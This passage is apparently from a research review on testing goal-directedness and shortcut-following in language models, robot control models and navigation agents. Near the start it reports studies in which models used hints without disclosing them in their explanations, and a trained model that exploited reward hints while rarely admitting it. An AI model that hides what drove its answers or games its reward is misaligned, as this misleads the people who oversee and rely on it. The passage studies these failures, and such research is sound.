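The false key is a conflict test, and researchers can run a similar test on any language model by adding a hint to its prompt. They ask each multiple-choice question once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to the hinted answer much more often than to other options, it is following the hint. The researchers then check whether the model's explanation mentions the hint.

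As with the corridor arrow, wrong hints are more informative than right ones. Suppose a model scores 60% without hints, 95% with right hints and 20% with wrong ones. It is following the hints, even on questions it could have answered alone. That might be reasonable if it has good grounds to trust the professor, so its explanation matters too. Readers can judge the source if the model cites the professor, but not if it invents a calculation leading to C.

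Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, arranged the example questions in the prompt so that the right answer was always A. This cue and others lowered the accuracy of two early chatbots by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 kinds of task. The chatbots often wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers without mentioning the cue.

Models that reason at length before answering do not reliably disclose the hints they use either. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning about 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. The researchers also trained a model on questions where a wrong answer earned the reward and a hint pointed to it. The model learned to exploit the hints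 on more than 99% of questions, but in most of the training environments it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

These models used hints without mentioning them, whereas Yang and colleagues' student mentioned a reference solution it did not have. Counting words such as "hint" can therefore miss real reliance or suggest reliance on something that is not there. A better test for a self-distilled model would be to put a wrong reference solution in the prompt for problems it can already solve, and measure how often its answer changes to match.

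## Robots that guessed the task from the scene and ignored the instruction

A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is a vision-and-language model adapted to control a robot. It receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and produces the movements of an arm and gripper. Most VLAs learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. Designers expect the model to use the instruction because it states the goal. But the people who record demonstrations tend to repeat one task many times in one scene. If every recording with a cabinet in view shows someone opening the cabinet, the model can infer the task from the cabinet and do without the instruction, much as some driving models did without a camera.

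Many VLA experiments use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects. It has four suites of ten tasks each, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. In Goal, all ten tasks start from the same scene, while in the other suites each scene is used for only one task. The test tasks are the same as the training tasks, with the objects shifted almost imperceptibly.

### Taking the instruction away

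*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared a VLA trained without instructions to one trained with them. The table gives their success rates.

| Test | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa (24 tabletop tasks) | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |
| SimplerEnv | 55.2% | near 0% |

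The model without instructions succeeded about 10% of the time on Goal, which is the rate a robot would achieve by picking one of the ten tasks at random and doing it perfectly. For SimplerEnv, the models trained on recordings of real robots but were tested in simulated scenes that looked different, so the visual cues from training no longer helped.

This partial-input baseline measures how well a model can infer the task from the scene alone. It does not show that a model given instructions ignores them, and the 97.4% on Goal shows that such a model can use them when necessary.

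In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested models without instructions, though the models had been trained with them. Average success on LIBERO fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for its predecessor, π0.

The researchers also built a conflict test, LIBERO-CF, which keeps the scene but asks for a different task that is possible there. π0.5 did what the instruction asked in 13.2% of trials and completed the scene's usual task in 60.9%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 0.4% and 78.6%. Lack of skill explains only part of this, because average success on the new tasks rose from 20% to 40% when the researchers removed the usual task's object from one set of scenes.

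### Nonsense text and missing objects

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) made more drastic changes in *LIBERO-PRO*. In one task, the robot had to put salad dressing in a basket. It still did so when the instruction was just "xxx". When the researchers put alphabet soup in the dressing's place, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the target object, the arm followed nearly the same path and grasped at empty space.

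The nonsense test is weaker evidence than it seems, because doing the scene's usual task may be a reasonable response to gibberish. Grasping when no object is there is harder to explain as a reasonable response, and it also suggests that the model was relying on a memorised movement rather than on seeing the object.

LIBERO-PRO also measures success after several kinds of change. Rewording the instruction or altering an object's colour or size made little difference. But when Zhou and colleagues moved the objects, or gave the models a new task built from familiar objects and actions, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell from over 80% to zero. π0.5 kept some of its success after the objects moved, but succeeded at 2% or less of the new tasks.

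A fault in how the benchmark's software delivered instructions to the model caused some of this collapse. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) corrected the fault and repeated the tests in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*. The table shows the success rates for π0.5.

| Suite | Original tasks | Objects moved, first report | Objects moved, corrected | New tasks, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
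| Spatial | 98% | 20% | 46.6% | 53.0% |
| Object | 98% | 17% | 18.2% | 11.0% |
| Goal | 98% | 38% | 34.2% | 21.2% |
| Long | 92% | 8% | 9.4% | 17.0% |

The corrected scores are still at least 42 percentage points below the scores on the original tasks, so the weakness is real. But the claim that π0.5 can hardly follow a new instruction was wrong.

### Why training hardly rewards attention to the instruction

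If a person can guess the instruction from the scene, then reading it tells them almost nothing new. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, put this in terms of information. Let *v* be the scene, ℓ the instruction and *a* the action. The *entropy* *H*(ℓ | *v*) measures how uncertain the instruction remains for someone who has seen the scene. The mutual information between instruction and action, given the scene, is

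*I*(*a*; ℓ | *v*) = *H*(ℓ | *v*) − *H*(ℓ | *v*, *a*) ≤ *H*(ℓ | *v*).

The left side is the most that the instruction can lower the average training loss, and it cannot exceed the uncertainty about the instruction itself. Suppose that a drawer in view means "open the drawer" in 99 recordings out of 100 and "close the drawer" in the other one. The entropy is then 0.056 nats, so a model that ignores the instruction loses at most that much. With ten equally common tasks in the same scene, as in LIBERO Goal, the limit is 2.3 nats, about 40 times as high. (Many VLAs train on a squared error instead, so the exact bound does not apply to them, but similar reasoning does.)

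The argument shows that the reward for using the instruction is small, not that every network will ignore it. Some datasets also fit the assumption less well than others. On a varied collection of real-world recordings, Lian and colleagues' model had a training loss of 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. The first is over 60% higher, although they call the two comparable.

Their repair, LangForce, adds a term to the training objective that rewards the model when its internal representation of the action helps to predict the instruction better than the scene alone does:

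log *p*(ℓ | *a*, *v*) − log *p*(ℓ | *v*).

On average, this quantity is the same mutual information as before, so it has the same upper limit. LangForce therefore cannot supply distinctions that the recordings lack, though it may help a model make better use of the few ambiguous scenes. It raised the success rate from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv and from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa. On a real Franka arm that had to pick out one of four vegetables, it succeeded in 97 of 120 trials, compared with 71 for the ordinary model. Lian and colleagues consider collecting more ambiguous scenes the more fundamental solution.

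Xu and colleagues' method, APT, deliberately trains the part of the network that generates movements on images alone at first, and adds the instruction only in a second stage. The instruction can still lower the loss only slightly, but by then the network has already learned most of what it can from the images.

APT's developers report an average of 27% on LIBERO-PRO's moved objects and new tasks, compared with 14% for LangForce and 11% for π0.5. Their figure for π0.5 matches the benchmark's original results, but its corrected scores in the table above average 26%. Zhang, Li and colleagues later compared the two models in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) and found APT about level with π0.5 on new tasks (30.9% against 29.6%) and clearly worse when objects had moved (18.8% against 31.7%). APT's results on a real arm are more encouraging. With unfamiliar objects, containers and surroundings,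 it succeeded in 28 of 40 trials, compared with 16 of 40 for π0.5.

### Tracing the visual cue

In *When Listening Becomes Easier* (October 2026), Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues studied how such cues affect a model's choice of action. They trained VLAs on two LIBERO tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, and then swapped the angles. π0 followed the camera angle in 99% of these crossed trials and never completed the task in the instruction. SmolVLA, a smaller model trained on the same demonstrations, never took this shortcut but still succeeded only 10% of the time.

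To find where the cue entered, the researchers blocked parts of *attention*, the mechanism by which tokens in these networks draw information from one another. One layer at a time, they stopped the tokens that produce the action from drawing on the image, the instruction or each other. They then checked whether the model's internal state moved closer to its usual state for the instructed task or for the task that went with the camera angle.

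In early layers, information from the image pushed the model's internal state towards the task that matched the camera angle. In SmolVLA, information from the instruction largely reversed this push in later layers. In models prone to the shortcut, the correction was weak or even in the wrong direction. So the data made the shortcut possible, but the network's design and earlier training helped determine whether the model used it.

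The repair, *task scrubbing*, adds a small classifier that tries to identify the task from the image features. Training improves the classifier while also changing the image features to make the task harder to identify. Because the features that reveal the task keep shifting, the instruction becomes a more dependable guide. A probe trained afterwards could still identify the task from the image, so scrubbing had made the model rely less on the cue without erasing it.

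The table shows results before and after scrubbing. In RoboTwin, another simulator, the cue was the background colour. On the real two-armed ALOHA robot, the cues were a cup's colour and a blue towel behind the cup. SmolVLA-V1 is SmolVLA with an older vision-and-language model inside.

| Model and test | Success, crossed cues | Shortcuts, crossed cues | Success, familiar cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, LIBERO | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
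| π0, LIBERO | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |
| π0, RoboTwin | 0% → 62% | 100% → 0% | 94% → 85% |
| π0.5, RoboTwin | 0% → 39% | 100% → 39% | 97% → 57% |
| SmolVLA-V1, real ALOHA | 0% → 100% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 97.5% |

The gains are large, but π0.5 lost much of its ordinary skill, and in one of its three LIBERO training runs it kept the shortcut almost entirely. Each experiment involved only two tasks, and the method needs a task label for every demonstration. The researchers also chose the strength of the scrubbing partly by how well it worked on crossed cues, which a designer could not do without already knowing which cue to cross.

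### When the instruction brings back an old movement

In LIBERO, the instruction usually identifies the task as reliably as the scene does. A model can therefore make the opposite mistake and repeat the movement it learned for an instruction, whether or not that movement suits the scene.

Chen and colleagues watched 381 trials in which π0.5 was given an altered scene or instruction. In 69% of them, it repeated the original behaviour, switched to another task from its training, or combined the two. For example, when asked to put a plate on a cabinet, it could skilfully put a bowl there instead. Its movements became incoherent in only 4% of trials.

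The robot usually followed an object that the researchers had shifted by 10 centimetres, so it was not moving blindly. But when they swapped two objects, it often went to where the named object had been. In all nine trials that combined a swap with a shift, the arm adjusted its path to reach the object now near that spot, though the instruction named the other one.

In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues separated the two mistakes by recording where the gripper first closed. They kept a familiar scene but asked for a different object, which had stood somewhere else in its own training scene. A robot that followed the scene would go to the usual task's location. One that had memorized a location for each instruction would go to where the requested object stood in training, and one that looked for the object would go to where it was now. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and a third model followed the scene.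 π0 and a variant of it went to the requested object's old location, as π0.5 usually did.

This doesn't fit well with the LIBERO-CF results, where π0.5 mostly did the scene's usual task. One possible reason is that many of that benchmark's instructions name things that were only in the background during training, or didn't appear at all, so the model hadn't learned any movement for them.

π0.5 had not lost the ability to find the object. When the researchers moved a wine bottle, the attention that linked the bottle's name to the image moved with it, while in π0 it did not. To see whether this information affected the arm, they blocked two routes in π0.5 separately. On one route, the instruction affects how the model processes the image, and the image then guides the action. On the other, the instruction reaches the action directly.

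With both routes open, the arm reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route blocked. So π0.5 was already using the image, but the direct route often overrode it. The two conflicted only when the object was not in its usual place.

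Their repair, *pathway-separated guidance*, needs no new training. If *m* is the movement the model would normally make, *g* is the part that depends on the image route and *d* is the part that depends on the direct route, then the robot makes the movement

*m* + 5*g* − *d*.

Fang and colleagues had earlier amplified the effect of the whole instruction. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with π0.5, that lowered success on the original LIBERO tasks from 96.7% to 87.7% and did not help with moved objects, presumably because it strengthened both routes at once. Treating the routes separately raised success with moved objects from 31.7% to 44.7% across three suites, and from 16.6% to 40.8% in the Object suite. Success rose from 29.6% to 34.3% on new tasks and fell only slightly, to 95.2%, on the original ones. All these results come from one model in simulation. The method also cannot restore a missing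 link between a name and an object, so it did not help with the barbecue sauce, which the model could not reliably pick out by name.

Chen and colleagues changed the demonstrations instead, so that the same instruction required different movements in visibly different scenes. They trained a real UR5e arm on 400 demonstrations, either all in one layout or spread over four. When objects were in positions that no demonstration had used, the arm succeeded in 3 of 40 trials after training on one layout and in 30 of 40 after training on four. Successes rose to 35 when each training update also paired demonstrations that shared an instruction but needed different movements.

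In LIBERO, the same approach raised π0.5's average success with moved objects from 36% to 59%, but the model learned to distinguish only what varied in the new demonstrations. When an instruction in the Spatial suite named a new destination, the model used the old one in 3 of 30 trials, down from 29. When the instruction named a different object, the model still picked up the bowl, because every Spatial instruction in its training had been about a bowl.

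## Looking for the goal inside a language model that navigates a grid

Part of π0.5's network tracked the moved wine bottle, but researchers who watched only the robot's arm would have missed this. That is one reason to look for goals inside a network as well as in its behaviour. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did both in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, in mazes where they could calculate every correct move.

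The model receives each maze as a grid of characters, with # for a wall, A for the agent and G for the goal. The designers instruct it in the prompt to reach G in as few steps as possible. It reasons in writing, chooses one move, and then receives the updated grid. It never has to explore or remember anything, because the designers supply the goal's position at every step.

### A useless key

The model chose a best move 97% of the time in the smallest mazes, which were seven squares wide, and 79% of the time in the largest, which were fifteen squares wide. Arghal and colleagues then reflected, rotated and transposed the mazes, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference across 300 pairs of mazes. This is decent evidence that the model hadn't learned a habit like the mouse's, which was to always run to the upper right corner.

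Other mazes had a key and a locked door that blocked the way. The model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. In a third maze, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67% of runs.

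These figures are hard to interpret without base rates. About 97% of moves in the mazes without a door were optimal, so the 75% is based on a small number of mistakes. Some of those would have been towards the key by chance, since in open space two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to any given square. To interpret the choice between the two routes, we need to know how often the model took the same route when there was no key. Arghal and colleagues ran that control but do not report this number. A mild attraction to the key is likely, but its size is uncertain.

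They suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. The prompt may also contribute, because it explains how keys work and stresses that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door. Repeating the test without that passage would help distinguish between the two explanations.

### Reading a map from the model's activity

At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of 2,880 numbers. Arghal and colleagues recorded these lists at the last three tokens before the model began to reason, and again at the last three before it gave its move. They then trained probes on the recordings. Given the numbers and the coordinates of one square, a probe classified that square as holding the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. Repeating this for every square produced a map.

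The better probe, a small neural network with 1,024 hidden units, classified around 70% of squares correctly, and 75.7% in mazes eleven squares wide. A linear probe, which can only compute weighted sums, classified only 39.1% correctly in those mazes. The better probe correctly labelled between 83% and 99% of goal squares, depending on the size of the maze, but it also labelled several neighbouring squares as the goal. Its best guess was still less than two steps from the goal on average.

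The researchers also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves all at once and another probe to estimate the distance to the goal.

| What the probes recovered | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Squares identified correctly | 75% | 60% |
| Next move predicted correctly | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| Average error in distance to the goal | 3.2 steps | 2.7 steps |

After the model reasoned, the map was harder to read from its internal activity and the next move was easier to read. Arghal and colleagues infer that reasoning shifts this activity from representing the layout of the maze towards the next move.

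The evidence for longer plans is weaker. Before the model reasoned, the decoder predicted all five of the next moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. But paths through a maze often continue in the same direction. If the model repeated its previous move 65% of the time, a decoder that predicted the first move with 41.5% accuracy and simply repeated it would get all five right about 0.415 × 0.65⁴ = 7.4% of the time.

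Arghal and colleagues also used the decoded maps to explain the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map, so they attribute many failures to an imprecise internal map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. However, some wrong moves would be right on an imprecise map by chance. The model's moves also fit the real maze better than they fit the decoded map in almost every condition, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the model were acting on that map. The researchers attribute this to having reduced an imprecise goal location to a single square. The decoded map's fit improved when they allowed several candidate squares, but extra candidates also make it easier for any move to count as right.

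### An aim or a copy of the prompt?

The prompt already contains the G, so a probe that finds the goal may only be detecting a copy of the input. In the corridor example, a probe could likewise recover the ball's position from the arrow-follower's network as long as the arrow is correct, even though the follower never looks for a ball.

The probes recovered walls less reliably than the goal, which suggests that the model does more than store the whole grid evenly. But A and G each appear only once, and a rare character may stand out whatever its role. The useless key would have been a good comparison, because if a probe could locate it as easily as the goal, locating the goal would be weak evidence of what the model was aiming for. An even better test would put two letters in the same grid and change only the sentence that names one of them as the goal, so any difference in the model's activity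 would have to come from the instruction.

A powerful probe can also learn much of the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's activity. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from a language model's activity, then assigned every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those labels. The model's activity cannot contain the random labels, so the probe has to memorize each word's label. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this *control task*.

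A probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on random labels. The difference, called selectivity, was 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, for a selectivity of 26 points. Because the larger probe did almost as well on random labels, its high score on parts of speech was much weaker evidence about the language model.

Arghal and colleagues' map probe was about the same size as the less selective one, and they report no control with random labels. Such a control could pair each goal square with a randomly chosen partner square and train the probe to find the partner. They did test whether the plan decoder was solving the maze itself, in which case larger decoders should always do better, and found that larger decoders did not always do better.

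Random labels are an imperfect control because, as *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out, the best way to predict them is to memorize them. A control can instead test for a particular shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) could have scored well just by detecting each recording's position in a chain of reasoning, so the researchers shuffled the labels among recordings from the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels still did clearly better than probes trained on the shuffled ones.

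### Changing the activity

Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that the model encodes the information, not that the model uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes this as a main limitation of the method and cites experiments in which removing an easily decoded property did not necessarily hurt the model's performance much.

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information inside the model and see whether its behavior changes. One method is *activation patching*, which copies activity from one run into another. Suppose the goal is on the right in one maze and on the left in another. If copying activity from the first run makes the model go right in the second, that activity influences its choice.

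Arghal and colleagues tried this and report the details in an appendix. They moved the agent or the goal so that the two mazes in each pair had no best move in common. Copying activity at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying activity at all layers at once did change it but, according to the main text, only at the grid tokens or the token just before the move.

Those successes reveal little, because replacing all the activity for the grid is nearly the same as showing the model a different grid, and replacing all the activity just before the move comes close to replacing the decision. The failures do not prove that the model does not use its map, because other layers may hold the same information and the grid in the prompt remains available to the model. The researchers found a map with their probes but did not show that it guides the model's moves.

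In October 2026, a team that included several of the same researchers reported further experiments on the same model. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the model's written reasoning affected its moves far more than changing its activity did. When given reasoning from a different situation, the model favoured the move from that situation, with an average probability of 60% to 67%. The team also inserted a sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched every time if its confidence had been below 70%, and 62.5% of the time if it had been at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed its choice in 9.6% of cases.

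By contrast, pushing the activity in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move only 3.6% of the time, the same rate as pushing it in a random direction. Completely replacing the activity of up to twelve tokens worked in 20.8% of cases.

The inserted sentence is a hint that can conflict with the goal, and the model usually followed it even though the G was visible. But the researchers asked for a move right after it, so the model had no chance to check the claim. The result shows that the model relies on its reasoning text, but not that it would keep following a bad hint.

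Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) report a successful intervention in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They gave a 32-billion-parameter model a list of programming tasks to carry out in order, and found 122 *attention heads*, separate units of the attention mechanism, whose output indicated the next task. When they copied that output from the model's processing of a Python program into its processing of a C++ program, the model carried out the same task in C++ up to 96% of the time. This goes well beyond decoding, because the copied activity caused the action and the model adapted the action to a new language. The activity was also more than a copy of the prompt, since it indicated which of the listed tasks came next.

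The model seems to keep returning to the prompt to work out what remains to be done, instead of storing this choice. The researchers changed what a wider set of 250 heads read from the task list, starting just before the model wrote its next piece of code. About 94% of the time, the model switched to the task on the substituted list. Sen Sharma and colleagues note that some philosophers would not say that such a model has a goal, because they think an agent must keep a single intention until it succeeds. Others allow an agent to retrieve its goal whenever it needs it.

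On that second view, information copied from the prompt can be a goal as long as it steers what the model does. This steering has not yet been shown in the maze model.

### Two ways to score goal-directedness

Other researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness from behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how well a proposed goal predicts an agent's actions. Let *U* be the reward that the goal assigns to each action, and let *k* be the number of available actions. They imagine an agent that chooses action *a* with a probability proportional to *e*<sup>β*U*(*a*)</sup>, where β represents how strongly it pursues the goal. For a single choice, the score is

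max<sub>β</sub> average of [log *p*<sub>β</sub>(*a*) − log(1/*k*)],

or how much better the best-fitting version of this agent predicts the real agent's actions than random guessing does. A mouse that turns towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. One that always does so scores log 2, or 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate motivation from skill. They define goal-directedness as

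(*R* − *R*<sub>0</sub>)/(*R*<sub>*c*</sub> − *R*<sub>0</sub>),

where *R* is the agent's average reward, *R*<sub>0</sub> is the reward for random actions, and *R*<sub>*c*</sub> is the most the agent could earn by fully using its capabilities. To estimate *R*<sub>*c*</sub>, they test the necessary skills separately. In one task, language models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after taking noisy measurements of their heights. The models measured each block fewer times than when estimating a height was their only task, so most did not use their full ability.

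The table shows both measures for the follower in the corridor, with each episode treated as one choice between left and right. The last column assumes that the follower can recognize a ball when tested separately.

| Arrow | MacDermott: goal is the ball | MacDermott: goal is to obey the arrow | Everitt: goal is the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Random | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Reversed | 0.69 | 0.69 | −1 |

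With a correct arrow, the follower gets the maximum score on both measures for pursuing the ball, even though it never looks for it. If the arrow points at random in 2% of episodes, its first score falls only to 0.64. It scores 0.69 with a reversed arrow because MacDermott and colleagues' measure treats reliably avoiding the ball as just as goal-directed as pursuing it. They suggest a version with a minus sign for such cases.

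Everitt and colleagues' measure can sometimes indicate a problem even when the arrow is correct. Suppose the follower can identify the right end only 75% of the time without an arrow, so its expected best is 0.75. With the arrow it succeeds every time, so its score is (1 − 0.5)/(0.75 − 0.5) = 2. According to Everitt and colleagues, a score above 1 means the tester has misjudged the agent's capabilities. Here it would mean something outside the tested skills is helping the agent.

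Neither group claims to have solved this problem. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score applies only to the situations in which they measure it, and suggest that deliberately changing those situations might help separate true goals from spurious ones. Everitt and colleagues measure only the pursuit of a goal stated in the prompt.

### Is there anything to measure?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen reject any objective measure of goal-directedness and argue that behaviour never determines exactly what a goal is. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece or any cheese, and it may want to eat it now or save it for later. Adding a second mouse makes the calculation much harder, because each animal's best move can depend on what it expects the other to do.

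They also object to probes for two reasons. Different networks, or even different parts of one network, may pursue the same goal in different ways. And a goal may not be entirely inside the agent. For example, a mouse may find cheese but be aware only of looking for something yellow.

To support the first of these objections, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a probe to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance. This is a good reason to doubt that a single probe could detect a goal in any network. It is weaker evidence against Arghal and colleagues' method, which probes the activity of only one network. Within one network, the same activity values are more likely to mean the same thing from one maze to the next.

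The best reply to the broader argument is that researchers rarely need a complete description of a goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the related point that these measures make their interpretation explicit by scoring behaviour against particular candidate goals. Reversing an arrow is enough to test the corridor robot, and researchers could similarly test the mouse that looks for something yellow by offering it a yellow object that is not cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers are clear about their assumptions.

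Their objection still applies when nobody has thought of the right candidate goal. For example, Langosco and colleagues could run their test with the permeable end wall only because they had thought of the wall as a candidate.

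## How to test whether the goal survives without the hint

If researchers suspect that an agent is following a hint, they can change the hint and see where the agent goes. The table lists six common tests, starting with the one that reveals least about what a trained agent is pursuing and building up to reversing the hint, which usually reveals most. Retraining comes last because it produces a new agent, so it mainly tests the task.

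| Test | Procedure | Comparison needed | False conclusion it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial-input baseline | Train a new model on the hint alone | The full model, and random guessing | The hint is enough, so the full agent uses nothing else |
| Blanking | Delete the hint from a trained agent's input | The same agent with the hint, and an agent used to blanks | The score fell, so the agent had the wrong goal |
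| Withdrawing partway | Show the hint, then remove it during the episode | The same agent with the hint throughout, and with no hint at all | The agent carried on, so it does not depend on the hint |
| Randomising | Use a hint from another episode | Episodes where the random hint is right, and where it is wrong | The score is no better than chance, so the agent has no skill |
| Reversing | Point the hint at a particular wrong place | How often the agent goes there without the hint | The agent followed the hint, so following it is its goal |
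| Retraining | Train new agents that never get the hint | Several agents trained with the hint | The new agents manage alone, so the original could too |

Blanking the hint and randomising it both break its link to the goal, but a random hint still looks like the hints from training. Removing the hint partway through tests whether the agent can remember what the hint showed, as well as whether it can act without it. DeepMind's sphere-collecting agent kept collecting spheres after its guide left, yet it also followed an "anti-expert" that visited them in the wrong order. Reversing the hint is informative only if the agent can learn the goal some other way, since otherwise the reversed hint is just a different instruction.

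### Finding a point in an unfamiliar house

Indoor navigation shows how easily people can misread a removal test. In *PointGoal navigation*, a simulated robot starts in a scanned copy of a real house and must reach coordinates such as "5 metres north, 3 metres west" of its starting point. It has a camera but no map. A sensor called GPS+Compass gives the robot its exact position and heading. The sensor counts as a supplied feature because real GPS is seldom precise indoors.

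Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation*, report that agents with perfect sensors reached the goal 99.6% of the time. Under realistic conditions, the same agents succeeded 0.3% of the time. Those conditions took away the sensor, added noise to the camera, and made the robot's movements imprecise, all at the same time, so the drop doesn't by itself show that the agents had only learned to make the sensor's numbers match the goal's.

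Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues (2022), in *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?*, kept the noise but restored the location sensor. Their agent succeeded 99.8% of the time, so a robot can cope with the noise if it knows where it is. But this was a new agent that worked from noisy depth images, so its result does not show how much the noise alone would have lowered the older agents' success rate.

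Without the sensor, the robot still receives the goal's coordinates at the start, but it has to keep track of its own movements. If it misjudges its heading by 10 degrees and travels 10 metres, it ends up about 1.7 metres from its estimated position. To succeed, it has to stop within 36 centimetres of the goal.

The researchers therefore tracked the robot's position with *visual odometry*, which estimates how far the robot has moved and turned by comparing two successive camera images. A program adds up these estimates, works out where the goal now lies, and passes the result to the policy in place of the sensor reading. *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents* (2020) had already separated position-tracking from navigation in this way. Zhao and colleagues used a better odometry model and, without retraining the policy, reached 71.7% on a public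 benchmark.

Partsey and colleagues then improved the odometry step by step without changing the policy. Each row of the table adds an improvement to the row above, except the last, which uses the true position.

| Source of position information | Success |
|---|---|
| Basic odometry, trained on 500,000 image pairs | 64.0% |
| Odometry model also knows which action the robot took | 72.1% |
| Mirrored and reversed image pairs, in training and in use | 77.0% |
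| 1.5 million image pairs | 85.2% |
| Larger network | 88.0% |
| 5 million image pairs | 96.0% |
| True position | 99.8% |

The policy's success rose as its position information improved, although the policy itself had not changed. This is strong evidence that the agent lacked information without the sensor but still had its goal and navigation skills. Performance can therefore fall after a removal because the agent has lost information, even if it still has the goal. When a removal test produces a large drop, it is worth supplying the same information another way to see whether performance recovers.

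The recovery does not show that the agent is pursuing the place rather than an estimated distance of zero. The two goals would differ if the position estimate were wrong, but an agent with either goal would then stop in the wrong place, because it has no other way to recognize the right place.

A success rate can also hide how close an agent came to its goal. When Partsey and colleagues put their system on a real robot without any adaptation, it succeeded in one of nine episodes (11%). But on average it covered 92% of the distance to the goal, and its main difficulty was stopping close enough. Someone who saw only the success rate might have concluded that the robot couldn't head toward the goal at all.

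### Navigating with the sensor alone

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, did the reverse and removed the camera while keeping the position sensor. These "blind" agents are a partial-input baseline for the navigation task. They succeeded in 95.1% of episodes in houses they had never entered, about the same as the 94.0% of an earlier agent with a depth camera. Their routes were less direct, with an efficiency score of 62.9% compared with 83.0%. (This score divides the length of the shortest route by the length of the agent's route, and counts failures as zero.)

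The sensor readings alone are therefore nearly enough for success, but they are hard to use because walls often block the direct route, and a blind agent finds a wall by bumping into it. When the researchers removed the agents' memory, success fell to nearly zero. Performance improved as the agents could remember more previous steps, up to about 1,000.

The researchers trained a decoder to draw a floor plan of the area within 2.5 metres of an agent's path, using the agent's memory at the end of an episode. The plan's overlap with the true plan averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained network that had moved along the same path. This control shows that the agent had learned to store the layout and that the decoder was not just guessing what houses usually look like.

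The researchers also tested whether an agent could use this information. They copied the first agent's final memory into a second blind agent, which had trained to use such memories, and sent it from the same starting point to the same goal. The second agent's efficiency score was 85.0%, because it took shortcuts and left out the first agent's detours. So the blind agents had built something like a map, which their success rate alone could not have shown, since a much simpler strategy could also have produced it. The researchers found no conclusive evidence of such maps in agents with a depth camera, perhaps because those agents did not need them.

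An agent's training also affected what it learned from its position sensor. When Wijmans and colleagues trained a blind agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it memorised the shortest routes. It then succeeded every time in that house but never in a new one.

### What an agent could ignore and what it does ignore

The blind agents show that an agent can navigate without a camera, but agents that have one may still rely on it. In *ROBUSTNAV*, Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) tested agents that had both a camera and the position sensor. Simulated dirt and water on the lens cut their success rate from 98.8% to 33.6%. These agents clearly relied on their cameras, even though agents in a different set of simulated houses had done almost as well without one.

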